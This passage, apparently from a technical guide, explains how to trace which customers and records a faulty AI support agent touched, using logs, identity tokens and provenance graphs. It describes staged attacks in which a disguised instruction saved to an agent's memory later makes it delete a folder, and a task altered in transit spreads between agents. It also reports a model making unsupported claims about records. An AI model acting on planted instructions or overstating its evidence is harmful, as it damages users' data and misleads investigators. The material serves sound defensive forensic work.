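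The parent-run identifier solves this if the harness recorded it. Investigators start with the 6,000 runs, add every run whose parent is one of them, and repeat until no new runs appear. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests giving all agents in a workflow the same correlation identifier, so that a single query returns the whole chain. If a sub-agent belongs to another company, the retailer will probably have only the request it sent and the answer it received.

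Scheduled jobs are easier to miss because they can run after the agent has been switched off. If a customer's parcel is late, the agent might schedule a £10 credit every week until it arrives. The scheduler issues each credit under its own account, so there is no model call and no agent run to stamp. Switching off the agent does not cancel the job, so the weekly credits continue.

Investigators need to find the tool calls that created such jobs and match them to the scheduler's list. They should also check the list for jobs with no matching call, since a script that the agent ran could have created them. Jobs that have already finished may no longer be on the list, so investigators should look for their effects in the payment log. They should check for other kinds of standing instructions in the same way, such as an email rule that forwards a customer's messages or a note that the agent saved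 for later runs to read.

### Accounts that several versions share

A service account is a login for software instead of a person, and a company may well use the same one for every version of an agent. If it does, either version could have issued any refund in the payment log that investigators cannot match to a harness record.

At OpenAI, many research workloads shared one credential, by design, for the internal service that supplied their software packages. If a log identifies users only by credential, investigators cannot tell from it which of those workloads made a request.

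The Coalition for Secure AI tells organisations to eliminate shared accounts in the first phase of adoption, but it also describes a "crew" pattern in which collaborating agents share a service account and carry a label for the group. The retailer's investigators could tell from the label that one of the support agents issued a refund, but not which one. If a company uses this pattern, each request should also carry an identifier for the individual agent and its version.

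An account's log can also include actions the agent never took. Synergetic Solutions' *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026), a fictional exercise for incident response teams, features a support agent called Harbor that makes 214 changes across 19 customers' data overnight. When the team checks the log of the system Harbor writes to, it finds that somebody used Harbor's credential 90 minutes before the ticket that prompted the changes was created. The request came from a network address outside the agent's own and used a function Harbor had never called to export every customer's guest records. The team also discovers a second credential with the same name, created by a former contractor's account. If the team attributed every action under Harbor's name to the agent, it could mistake a data theft for a software fault. Logging the credential's unique number and the network address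 along with the credential's name helps to distinguish the two.

### Agents that act under a person's name

Records are hardest to separate when the agent logged in as a person. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for online login, told NIST that this makes the agent's actions indistinguishable from the person's in every audit log. Its members reported seeing this at private equity firms, where AI assistants log in to email and document systems. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, describes the same problem with agents that run on an employee's computer with the employee's account and permissions.

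Suppose a supervisor at the retailer lets the agent issue large refunds under her login, and the payment log lists 300 refunds in her name over the 72 hours. The harness log contains matching tool calls for 180 of them. The other 120 are probably hers, but only if the harness logged every call. The network address can help show who issued a refund, and so can timing, since nobody issues forty refunds in a minute by hand. Neither is conclusive, so a refund that investigators cannot attribute should stay in the candidate set.

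The Coalition for Secure AI recommends on-behalf-of tokens, which the company has to set up before an incident. These are short-lived credentials with one field for the person (the subject) and another for the agent (the actor). With such a token, the payment system can log that the support agent issued the refund on the supervisor's authority. The system has to log both fields, however, because if it keeps only the subject, the log will again show only the supervisor's name.

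### What new identity standards would change

Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, propose a NIST project to help companies distinguish agents from people, link each logged action to the agent that took it, and track where prompts and data came from. The planned result is a practice guide with worked examples, and the first phase leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources. The paper leaves open what information an agent's identity must include, and whether that identity should be fixed or change with each task. It drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference listing. NIST has published a summary of the comments, but *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the web page of NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge, still lists the project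 as soliciting comments. (The page uses SI, for "Super Intelligence", where the paper had AI.)

Much of the technology already exists. NIST points to SPIFFE, which gives each running program its own cryptographic identity, and OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens. It also mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development for recording who authorised a request and passing that information along a chain of people and agents. If the retailer's payment and address systems adopted these and logged the results, that would remove most of the confusion over shared accounts and borrowed logins.

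The IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, is considering the trail as a whole. The IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a draft from May, aims to let auditors reconstruct the full chain from a user's intent to the final action, including any delegation along the way. It is at an early stage. The IETF's records list a request for an exploratory session on the subject, by Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, as declined in July. A session did take place at the organisation's later meeting in San Francisco, according to Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*

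Flanagan, who writes about digital identity, reports that participants at the same meeting discussed a confusion in OAuth between the identity of a piece of software and that of one running copy. Investigators need both, as well as the version. If the support agent kept one identity for its whole life, that identity would show that the agent issued a refund, but not which of the retailer's two versions did. The Coalition for Secure AI's guidance makes version details an optional part of the identity, so a company could follow the guidance and still have to review 60,000 conversations. The manifest will probably matter more than any of these standards for telling versions apart.

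More detailed identifiers also reduce privacy. Flanagan worries that information exchanged to establish trust in an agent could let different services link one person's activities, and perhaps infer that the person has a medical condition or is looking for a new job. The retailer can lower this risk by sending outside companies a random identifier for each run and keeping private the list that connects each identifier to a customer and version.

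### When the fault began

So far the search has covered the 72 hours in which version 2 was live. But the fault window, the period in which the faulty behaviour could have occurred, may have started earlier. Perhaps the manager reworded the refund instructions two weeks before the release, and the old version had been overpaying a few customers since then. The release may only have made the problem frequent enough for somebody to notice. The retailer handles about 20,000 conversations a day, so starting the window 14 days earlier would add about 280,000 conversations to the candidate set.

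The manifest history lists the dates on which the fault could have entered. Without manifests, investigators have to assemble that list from code repositories, settings pages, index rebuilds and the model provider's announcements. A change on the right date is not necessarily the cause. In the Harbor exercise, the provider had announced a new model the evening before the bad changes, and an engineer started drafting a rollback and a note to customers before anybody had evidence that the model was responsible.

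To test whether the fault predates version 2, investigators can rebuild an earlier version from its stored parts and replay the logged inputs from conversations in which version 2 issued a wrong refund. They have to replace the tools with dummies that return the logged results, or the test will pay out real money. If the earlier version also requests a wrong refund, the window has to start no later than that version's release. The replay works only if the retailer kept copies of the parts, because a fingerprint can identify an old prompt or index but cannot recreate it.

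A test that finds no error is much weaker evidence, because the model's output varies from one attempt to the next. If a version makes the error with probability $p$ on a given input, the chance of seeing no error in $n$ independent attempts is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If an error occurs 2% of the time, there is a 67% chance that 20 attempts will all miss it. It takes about 150 attempts to bring that chance below 5%. If 5,400 of the old version's conversations resembled the test case, an error this rare would still mean about 108 wrong refunds. Engineers can reduce the variation by switching off the random choice of words, but then they are testing a setting that the customers' conversations never used.

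Replays can mislead for other reasons too. The provider may have retired the old model. If an earlier version looks up a different order from the one in the log, the dummy tool has no result to return. The original error may have depended on something outside the logged input. In the study of leftover server data that Shah and Kathrotia cite, rebuilding the server's stored results corrected every decision that the leftover data had changed, so a replay on a fresh server would have produced the right decision each time and wrongly cleared the version. Shah and Kathrotia expect this problem mainly where a server keeps its intermediate results across an abandoned step, so it may not affect the retailer.

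A replay shows only what a version could have done, so the retailer should use replays to decide how far back to look, then compare the refunds recorded in the payment log for that period with their orders. It should set a separate search period for the wrong addresses, which may have started on a different date.

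## Which customers and records were touched

Once investigators have the list of tool calls, they need to turn it into a list of people. The calls contain account numbers, order numbers and sometimes only a search term, so investigators cannot simply copy names from the log. They also need to know whether the agent read each record, changed it, disclosed it to somebody, or used it to produce something else.

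### Read, changed, disclosed and derived

| Relation | Example | Where the evidence is | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | A search for "Smith" returns 25 accounts | The tool result in the harness log, or the database's access log | One or both of these logs |
| Changed | The agent replaces a delivery address | The database's change history | Fields that nobody chose to track |
| Disclosed | The agent tells one customer another customer's address | The message and its recipient | A link from the text to the person it describes |
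| Derived | The agent writes a summary from several records | The prompt and the finished text | Which records the summary came from |

A single run can touch records in all four ways. Suppose Anna Smith asks the retailer's agent to confirm her delivery address. The agent searches for "Smith", gets 25 accounts, takes the address from Alan Smith's row, quotes it to Anna and saves it in her account. It has read 25 records, changed Anna's and disclosed Alan's address, and Anna's new address is derived from Alan's record. The change history lists only Anna, so the disclosure of Alan's home address to a stranger shows up only in the search result and the message.

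Changes usually leave the best evidence, but even a change history has gaps. Many companies store customer records in Salesforce. According to Salesforce's *Field Audit Trail*, the standard history covers up to 20 fields for each type of record, keeps changes for 18 to 24 months and cannot track long text fields. If an agent rewrites a long delivery note, the history will not contain the old wording.

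Deleting a record also deletes its standard history, so a faulty agent that deletes an account can erase the evidence of what it did to it. A paid archive tracks up to 200 fields and keeps its copies after the record is deleted. By default, though, it copies the history only after 18 months, so it would miss changes to an account that the agent edited one day and deleted the next.

### Why reads leave so little evidence

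Many systems have no log of reads, partly because somebody has to switch it on. According to the *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, Google Cloud's services always log configuration changes. Except for one database product, they do not log access to users' data by default, because those logs can be very large. The same default applies to Google Cloud's servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. With these settings, investigators could see who changed an agent's permissions but not which customer records the agent opened.

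The agent's own trace may not show which records it retrieved either. When an agent retrieves documents, OpenTelemetry's conventions call for recording the data source's identifier, if there is one, but recording the list of retrieved documents is opt-in. The retailer might therefore know that the agent searched the customer database at 14:02, but not whose records it found.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that logging full results would fill the log with personal data and make it a valuable target for attackers. One compromise is to log which records a search returned but not what they contained. Investigators could then use the change history to work out what each record contained at the time. For the retailer, 25 nine-digit account numbers would take up about 250 bytes per search. Salesforce's *ApiEvent*, a log of read requests, stores each query's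 text, the number of rows and the record identifiers. Companies have to buy an add-on to use it, and with the same add-on Salesforce keeps its downloadable event log files for a year by default. The log should also list the fields that the search returned, because a list of names exposes less than a list of names and addresses.

Some incidents involve only reads. On 4 June 2025 Asana, which makes project management software, found a bug in its MCP server that could show one organisation's data to users at another. No attacker was involved. The leak had lasted a month, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. A change history would not record this kind of leak, because reading a record does not change it. Asana's notice, quoted in UpGuard (2025), told customers that the bug "could have potentially exposed certain information". Those customers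 belong in the candidate set, but the notice does not confirm that anyone saw their data.

### From a list of actions to a list of people

Investigators first extract every identifier from the arguments and results of the tool calls. They have to look up the account for some of these, such as when a refund call contains only an order number. They also add the person the agent was acting for, who may not own the record that changed. In Synergetic Solutions' fictional Harbor exercise, all 214 changes carry the number of a single support ticket, which a hostel opened. The changed records belong to 19 other customers, so a list based on the ticket would include the hostel but miss all the customers whose records changed.

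Next, investigators join the tool calls to the receiving system's own log. For address changes, the query might look like this:

```
SELECT call.run, call.time, change.company, change.account,
       change.old_value, change.new_value
FROM tool_calls AS call
LEFT JOIN change_history AS change
       ON change.request_key = call.request_key
WHERE call.run IN faulty_runs
  AND call.tool = 'change address'
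```

`faulty_runs` lists the runs that the faulty version handled, including those of its sub-agents. Each row of the output links one change to the run that made it, except that the `LEFT JOIN` also keeps calls with no matching change. Those calls may have failed or may have changed a field that the history does not track. Searching from the change history instead finds changes that match no tool call, like the twenty refunds missing from the harness log.

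The query relies on an identifier that both systems store. For reads, Salesforce lets the calling software attach its own identifier to a request and saves it in the log. But the identifier may contain only letters, digits, hyphens and underscores. Salesforce stores an empty value if it contains any other character, such as the colon in "run:7741". A team can catch this before an incident by sending a test request and checking the log.

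Without a shared identifier, investigators must match entries by account, record and time. The two systems' clocks may differ by a few seconds, but investigators can measure the difference from entries that have only one possible match. If a supervisor and the agent changed the same address in the same minute, investigators may be unable to tell from the times who made which change, so the case stays in the candidate set.

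The third step is to work out which accounts belong to the same person. Suppose the retailer's 9,000 changes affected 5,050 accounts, but some customers had registered twice, so merging the duplicates leaves 4,800 customers. Investigators should keep doubtful pairs separate, because if they merge the accounts of two different people called John Smith, one of them might never hear from the retailer, while a missed duplicate only means that one customer gets two letters.

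Account numbers may also repeat across tenants, the separate organisations that share one software system. If a vendor supplies the same support agent to several shops, each shop may have its own customer 20318, so the query includes the company. Investigators should take the company from the changed record, because a call may reach records outside the tenant where it started. In the Harbor exercise, the system the agent writes to returns results for all tenants when a request omits the tenant number.

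Finally, investigators compare the values before and after each change. To judge whether a change was right, they also need the customer's message or, for a refund, the order and any approval. If the history lacks the old value, the harness log may have it in the result of an earlier lookup, since an agent often looks up a record before changing it.

### Up to 50,000 row views

The 4,800 customers include only those whose records changed. In 2,000 of its 6,000 runs, the new version also ran a customer search that returned up to 25 rows, for a maximum of 50,000 row views (2,000 × 25). The number of distinct people is unknown unless somebody logged the results, because searches for a common surname might return the same 25 accounts dozens of times.

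The agent touched between 4,800 and 54,800 customers, counting both changes and searches. This range leaves out anyone whose record the agent opened individually but did not change.

Partial logs can narrow the range. If the database logged only row counts, and they add up to 31,000, the maximum falls from 54,800 to 35,800, but the retailer still cannot identify anyone affected. If the harness logged the search terms, investigators can repeat the searches, preferably on a backup from the same day, because customers may since have changed their names or closed their accounts. Even on a backup, a search that stops at 25 rows may not return the same 25, so the people it finds belong in the candidate set.

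Whether these people are part of the incident depends on why the agent searched. If the old version and human staff routinely run the same searches, appearing in one is a normal result of another customer's request. But if the old version looked customers up by order number and the new version searched by surname alone, the fault caused the agent to read the records of people who had nothing to do with the conversation. The retailer should keep the list in either case, because the agent could have included any of these people's details in a message to somebody else.

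### Touched or affected

Some customers are hard to classify even when the logs are complete. In the simplest case, the faulty version made a correct change, which touched the customer's record without affecting the customer. Investigators should clear only that action, not the customer, because the same run may also have given the customer a false deadline. They should remove a customer from the candidate set only after clearing every action that touched that customer.

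A wrong change that somebody later overwrote is easier to miss. Suppose the agent entered a wrong address at 10:14 on Tuesday, and the customer corrected it at 16:30 on Wednesday. If investigators compare Monday's backup with Friday's database, they see the right address in both, but the change history shows that the address was wrong for about 30 hours. The record was therefore affected, and so was the customer if anything used the address during that time, for example to send a parcel.

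The hardest case is a record that the agent read into its prompt but apparently never used. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log how retrieved information influenced an agent's decisions. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' actions, similarly lists what to record, including the later steps that used a tool's result. But a harness can log what entered the prompt much more easily than what the model did with it.

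One approach is to compare the agent's output with its inputs. *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that finds the passage in each input document that best matches each output sentence, then attributes the sentence to the document with the closest match. For text from three models, it identified the right type of source for 66% to 79% of sentences. The test used fewer than 80 sentences per model, and the program only had to choose between the user's message, a web page and the model's own knowledge. Identifying the right customer among 25 similar rows may be harder if the agent paraphrased what it read. If it copied an address word for word, an ordinary text search will find it.

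*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) takes another approach, using a program that removes or alters a suspected source and tests whether the agent would still have made the same decision. The retailer could delete Alan Smith's row from the logged prompt and run the model again several times. If the model stops saving Alan's address in Anna's account, his row probably caused the error. If the model still saves that address there, the result is harder to interpret, because the address may also appear elsewhere in the prompt.

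Investigators can usually find out whether the agent disclosed a record without knowing what influenced the model. They can search everything the run sent out or saved, including messages, arguments to outside tools and notes for later runs. If Alan's details appear in none of these, there is no sign that the agent passed on what it read in his record. Someone should still read any summaries, since a phrase like "the customer who complained about the broken cot" may identify a person without naming them.

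### From candidate to confirmed

Investigators should mark each case as confirmed, cleared or open, and note the records that support the decision. They should not settle an open case with the most plausible explanation, which is especially tempting when a language model is helping with the search.

In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how two models handle such cases. They used 64 saved actions by agents in a simulated bank, such as a transfer to a particular account. For each action, they asked the models which earlier records contained the value the agent had used, such as an account number, and which of those records the agent had cited as its basis. The agents cited records by short labels such as "in-3". For 28 of the actions, the models needed a table linking labels to records to answer the second question, and the researchers withheld it.

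One of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found every earlier record containing the value. But in 26 of the 28 cases it also made a claim about the cited record that the evidence could not support. Twenty-two of those claims happened to be right, but nobody could have identified the four wrong ones from the evidence the model had. When the researchers supplied the table, Sonnet gave a correct, supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels gave the justified answer in all 64 cases, with or without the table. When the table was needed but missing, the program reported that the evidence was insufficient.

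The retailer should therefore use ordinary database queries to link tool calls to customers, and check any link that a model suggests against the records. It should also be careful with matching values. If the agent refunded £40 and an earlier record contains that figure, the agent may have taken the amount from that record, but many other orders probably cost £40 too. Even when investigators can link a citation to a record, the citation shows only which source the agent named. Yun and colleagues don't claim that it shows what influenced the decision.

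### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025, hundreds of companies had to find out which of their records an attacker had taken through an AI chat agent's access. The agent, Drift, is made by the software company Salesloft, and businesses use it to talk to visitors on their websites. Many had connected it to their Salesforce databases with access tokens, which work like passwords for software. The attacker stole these tokens and used them to export data from at least 8 to 18 August, according to Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Although an attacker caused this incident, the requests used the agent's valid credentials and the evidence was in other companies' systems, as with a faulty agent.

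Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The Hacker News (2025) later reported, in September, that 22 companies had confirmed an impact. The other organisations may also have been affected, since some may still have been searching and others may have chosen not to announce what they found.

The stated scope also changed. On 26 August, Larsen and colleagues passed on Salesloft's view that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Two days later, they reported that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They now advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised. Until then, a company that used Drift only for email would have been considered unaffected.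 The period under investigation grew too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reported that Google's security firm Mandiant later traced the intrusion to a Salesloft account on the code-hosting site GitHub, which the attacker had accessed between March and June.

Each company had to search the logs of its own connected systems to find out what the attacker had taken. For Salesforce, Google recommended checking Drift's logins and the query log, and asking Salesforce for the exact queries the attacker had run. Google also published the network addresses and software names the attacker had used. If Drift itself had been faulty, its requests would probably have come from its usual addresses, so customers would have needed a list of the faulty runs from Salesloft.

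Cloudflare (2025), an internet security company, published a detailed account of how it worked out what an attacker had taken from its Salesforce database. The attacker first logged in on 12 August. On 17 August they exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare reconstructed the export from the remaining logs and concluded that the attacker had taken the text and contact details but no attachments.

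The attacker had copied the text of the support cases in bulk, so Cloudflare did not have to work out which rows a search had returned. Its staff scanned the text for passwords and similar secrets that customers might have included. They found 104 tokens for Cloudflare's own services and no sign that anyone had misused them. Salesforce and Salesloft had alerted Cloudflare on 23 August, and Cloudflare notified all the affected customers on 2 September.

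Elastic, a search software company, was not notified that it was affected but investigated anyway because it used Drift. Its Salesforce database was not affected, but the attacker may have been able to read one employee mailbox through Drift Email. Elastic scanned that mailbox, found a small number of messages containing login details that might still have worked, and contacted the customers concerned.

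## What other systems and agents did with the outputs

Suppose Anna Smith's account held Alan Smith's address from 10:14 on Tuesday, when the retailer's support agent saved it there, until she corrected it at 16:30 on Wednesday. To find out what happened as a result, investigators have to follow the address into other systems:

- Tuesday, 10:14: The account database sends the warehouse a webhook, an automatic message that one system sends another when something changes. The warehouse software saves the new address.
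- Tuesday, 15:20: The warehouse prints a label for Anna's order, and the parcel leaves for Alan's house.
- Tuesday, 18:05: A fraud-checking agent, which reviews accounts with recent refunds, finds that Anna and Alan have the same address. It adds a note to both accounts: "possible duplicate customer".
- Tuesday, 18:06: A program that looks for such notes puts a hold on both accounts, so neither customer can place an order.

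Anna's correction triggers another webhook, which updates the warehouse's copy but doesn't bring back the parcel, delete the notes or lift the holds. Alan can't place an order either, although the support agent never changed his account.

### Drawing the chain as a graph

A provenance graph represents such a chain by linking actions, data and actors to show what came from what. The web standards body W3C recommends a vocabulary for these graphs called PROV, which has three kinds of node. An entity is a piece of data or another thing, such as the address in Anna's account or the label on her parcel. W3C defines an activity as something that happens over a period of time and acts on or with entities, such as printing a label. An agent is whatever is responsible for an activity or an entity, according to a summary by Dublin Core, a metadata standards organisation. Agents in PROV therefore include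 people and companies as well as software, and Anna is one when she corrects her address.

The edges between nodes have standard names:

| PROV relation | What it links | Example |
|---|---|---|
| used | An activity to an entity | Printing the label used the warehouse's copy of the address |
| wasGeneratedBy | An entity to an activity | The label came from the printing |
| wasDerivedFrom | An entity to another entity | The warehouse's copy came from the address in Anna's account |
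| wasAssociatedWith | An activity to an agent | Version 2 of the support agent carried out the address change |
| actedOnBehalfOf | An agent to another agent | The support agent acted for Anna |

PROV's edges point from an effect back to its cause. Investigators who want to know what happened next have to follow them in reverse, so the arrows in this drawing run forwards in time. Activities are in parentheses:

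```
search result --> (change address) --> wrong address in Anna's account

wrong address --> (webhook) --> warehouse copy --> (print label) --> label

wrong address --> (fraud check) --> two notes --> (apply holds) --> two holds
```

The graph needs a separate node for each value of the address. Anna's account has had three: her old address, Alan's address and the corrected one. A label printed on Thursday uses the corrected address, so a search that starts from Alan's address will not reach that label. If the graph had a single node for "Anna's address", every parcel the retailer ever sent her would look affected.

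Logs usually show what an activity generated, but it is harder to establish what the activity used. Nian and colleagues point out that a trace shows what each step did but not what it relied on, so somebody has to infer the dependencies. The warehouse log, for example, may show only that the software printed Anna's label at 15:20. If the software keeps one address per customer, investigators can work out from the time which address it must have read. The fraud-checking agent had many accounts in its prompt, so the time alone doesn't show which of them it relied on.

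### Searching forward

Once the logs are joined, a short algorithm finds everything that could have depended on the faulty changes:

```
reached = the faulty changes, each with the time it took effect
for each event in the joined logs, from earliest to latest:
    if the event used an item in reached, after that item's time:
        add everything the event generated to reached,
        with the time of the event
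```

For Anna's account, the search starts with the wrong address at 10:14. The webhook used that address, so the search adds the warehouse's copy, and later the label, the notes and the holds. It leaves out a label the warehouse printed at 09:50, before the change. It also leaves out Anna's correction, because she typed the new address herself.

If the clocks agree, one pass through the logs in time order is enough, since causes come before their effects. But if the warehouse clock is five seconds slow, its log may show the webhook arriving before the agent changed the address, and the search will miss the parcel. Investigators should correct for the difference first, or allow a margin of a few seconds and accept some extra candidates.

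The retailer would run a single search for all the faulty changes. If it does not yet know which of the 9,000 changes are wrong, it can start from all of them, provided each item in the results is labeled with the number of the change that led to it. When investigators find that a change was correct, they can clear the items that depend only on that change.

The search developed from BackTracker, a 2003 tool that searches in the opposite direction to help administrators find out how an attacker broke into a computer. It logs which programs start other programs and which files they read and write. The administrator picks a suspicious file or program, and BackTracker finds the earlier events that could have affected it. King, Mao and colleagues extended the tool in *Enriching intrusion alerts through multi-host causality* to search forward as well, using the same log. In one of their examples,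 an attacker replaces the command that lists files with a program that also sends out users' private files. A forward search from the replaced command shows whose files it leaked.

They also extended the search across several machines by matching each message one machine sent with another machine's record of receiving it. In a test, they released a worm among four web servers that were also handling ordinary traffic. The logs covered 20 minutes and contained 95,943 objects, such as files and programs, and more than 1.6 million events. Starting from an alarm on one server, the tool searched back to the server where the worm had entered, then forward to the other two.

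The worm made this easier because it did much the same thing on every server. The tool identified the pattern while searching backwards and used it to choose which connections to follow forwards. The retailer has no common pattern to look for, because a wrong address leads to a label in one system and a hold in another. King and colleagues could track only machines they controlled, and the retailer may not control its warehouse's systems.

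### When everything seems to depend on everything

The search adds everything that could have depended on a faulty change, which may be far more than what actually did. Long-running programs cause most of this excess. If a browser has read 200 web pages and then saves a file, an ordinary log can't show which page the file came from, so the file appears to depend on all 200. Security researchers call this dependence explosion, or dependency explosion.

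*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, by Lee, Zhang and Xu, describes a staged attack in which a user visited 11 websites and received 14 emails over 29 minutes. The user clicked a link in one of the emails, and the browser downloaded malware. A backward search from the malware produced a graph with 354 edges. The browser alone had 225 connections, any of which could have been the source.

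To solve this, they divided each program's activity into units. Most long-running programs have a central loop that handles one email, page or request at a time, and each pass through the loop becomes a unit. The researchers also logged when one unit passed data to another, for example when the part of the browser that displays a page has another part save a file. With units, the graph shrank to 23 edges and still led to the right email and website. The extra logging slowed programs by less than 1.4%.

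Shrinking the graph can remove links that an investigator needs. Lee and colleagues also tried an older method that starts a new segment whenever a program reads from the network. It reduced the graph to 145 edges but broke the link to the email, so an investigator using it would not have found where the attack began. In a forward search, the same mistake would remove affected customers from the candidate set.

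An agent with a long context has the same problem as the browser. *Ghost in the Agent* defines the context at any step as all the inputs, outputs and reasoning that came before it. In principle, every action therefore depends on everything the agent has read so far during the run.

Suppose the fraud-checking agent reviewed 10,000 accounts over the 72 hours, in 200 runs of 50 accounts each, and wrote a note on every account. Of these accounts, 300 contained a wrong value from the support agent. If each note depended only on its own account, 300 notes would be suspect. If each note depended on the whole context, it would be suspect as soon as the agent had read one wrong account in that run. With the wrong accounts spread at random, the chance of this for the $k$-th account in a run is

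$$1 - 0.97^k$$

The chance that a note is suspect is 3% for the first account in a run and 78% for the fiftieth. The average over a run is 49%, so about 4,900 of the 10,000 notes would be suspect.

The retailer could have avoided most of this by giving the agent one account per run. Each run would then be separate, so a wrong value in one account could not influence the note on the next unless the agent saved something for later runs. This precaution is easy to take, but it would work poorly for an agent that has to compare accounts.

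Finer tracking can help if the runs are already long. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a graph with separate edges for each argument of a tool call instead of edges for the whole context. If the fraud-checking agent adds a note to account 20318, one edge shows which earlier result supplied the account number and another shows where the text of the note came from. When the recorded source of a value doesn't match any step in the run, *Agent-Sentry* labels it unknown and treats it as hostile. The equivalent when investigating the extent of an incident is to keep the case in the candidate set.

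Edges of this kind follow values, so they can miss cases where something influences an agent without being copied. After finding several customers who seem to share an address, the fraud-checking agent might judge the next account more harshly, even though its note on that account contains nothing from the earlier ones. NeuroTaint, the program from *Ghost in the Agent*, looks for influence both with and without copying after a run. It first checks whether an action repeats the wording or meaning of a suspected source, and tests the effect of removing the source only if it finds no match. It can also follow content that an agent saves in one session and uses in another.

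The researchers tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios and designed half of them so that content from an untrusted source would influence a later action. Its precision of 0.921 and recall of 0.935 mean that it found 187 of the 200 real cases and raised 16 false alarms among the other 200. If it did as well on the 4,900 suspect notes, and 300 of them depended on a wrong value, people would have to check only about 650 notes, and it would miss about 20 of the 300. But the scenarios are staged attacks, in which the source often contains an explicit instruction. A wrong address that makes an agent slightly more suspicious is probably harder to detect.

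Investigators also need to check which kind of dependency a tool records. *From Agent Traces to Trust* distinguishes between evidence that supports a conclusion and anything that influenced it. A false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting any conclusion. A graph of supporting evidence alone helps check whether an answer has good sources, but it leaves out many of the effects of an incident. None of the benchmarks for tracing agents that the same survey catalogued tests a complete chain, so there is little evidence on how much of a chain these tools recover.

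### PROV-AGENT and Agent-BOM

Two recent projects build graphs specifically for agents. The first, *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025), extends PROV with nodes for tool executions, model calls, prompts and responses. Edges link each model call to the prompt it used and the response it generated, and each tool execution to the model call whose response it relied on. The same graph includes the steps of ordinary programs, so a search can continue past the agent's own steps into those programs. Developers add a line of code above each tool and wrap each model call, and the logging software, Flowcept, then records the inputs and outputs.

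The researchers designed their example around a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, which builds a part in layers. For each layer, a physics model tests several control settings, another program scores them, and an agent chooses one. The agent also uses that choice when deciding on the next layer, so one bad choice can affect the rest of the part.

Souza and colleagues list five questions that can be answered from the graph, such as which prompt and response led to a surprising decision. Two involve searching forward: how a decision influenced later activities, and where faulty data came from and how it spread. They ran the queries on a workflow that imitates the printing process, because the live link between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development. The test shows that the queries are possible, but it doesn't measure how many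 dependencies the graph misses or how much overhead the logging adds. A forward search in this workflow would return every layer after a bad choice, including layers on which the agent would have made the same decision anyway.

The software records the agent's identifier and name but not its version, although the design allows for one. The retailer would have to add the version before it could start a search from the faulty runs.

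*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent-BOM, a two-layer graph designed with attacks in mind. One layer contains things that can exist before a run, such as models, prompts, tools and long-term memory. The other contains what happens during a run, including inputs, goals, reasoning, decisions and actions. Edges between the layers show, for example, that an action wrote to memory or that a later run read from it. Each node and edge can also include security details, such as how far to trust a source or whether a user confirmed an action.

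An audit starts from a suspicious node or edge, searches backward for its source and forward for its effects, then checks whether the path meets a rule's conditions. One rule covers failures that spread between agents. To apply it, the audit follows messages from agent to agent to see whether the same error reappears.

Li and colleagues built the graph for OpenClaw, a system whose agents can read files, send emails and save memories, and staged four attacks on it. In one attack, an instruction to delete a folder looked like a maintenance rule, so an agent saved it to memory. In a later session, the agent retrieved the instruction and deleted the folder. The graph connected the two sessions through the saved memory, a link that separate traces would not have shown. In another attack, someone altered a task on its way to one agent, which passed it on to a second. The graph showed that the altered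 task had reached both agents.

The researchers report that Agent-BOM reconstructed the chain of events in all four attacks. In these demonstrations, the researchers knew what they were looking for, and they give no figures for missed or false paths. They acknowledge that incomplete logging will produce an incomplete graph. They also leave ordinary model errors out of scope, and most of the retailer's wrong addresses would be errors of this kind. The forward search could still be useful for these errors, but somebody would have to find the starting points another way.

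PROV-AGENT seems closer to what the retailer needs, because its graph can include an ordinary program like the one that prints labels. Agent-BOM covers saved memories and messages between agents more fully. Either graph can include events in the warehouse only if the warehouse supplies the records.

### Where a trace identifier stops

Teams that don't build a graph usually rely on a trace identifier. The harness creates a random identifier when a run starts and sends it with every request, normally in a header (a line of technical information that accompanies the content). The header also identifies the operation that made the request. The next service logs both identifiers and passes the trace identifier on with its own requests. If every service does this, one search returns the whole chain in order.

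A service that ignores the header breaks the chain, and the services after it will start new traces. Many companies also keep only a sample of their traces to save storage, so a trace can be missing even where every service passed the identifier on. Other breaks are harder to avoid:

| Where the trace stops | Why | What can still link the records |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | The message waits for another program, and the header may not be saved with it | The message's own identifier |
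| Batch job | One job handles thousands of changes under a single identifier | The record numbers and the time the job started |
| Email | The recipient's mail program ignores the sender's trace | The recipient, the time and any order number in the text |
| Text that a person copies | Copying text doesn't copy the identifier | A search for a distinctive phrase |
| Shared storage | One run leaves a file and another reads it days later | The file's name or fingerprint, and a log of reads |
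| Another company | It may replace the identifier, and its logs are private | An order or tracking number that both companies store |
| Summary by an agent | Many records become one text | The list of records in the agent's prompt |

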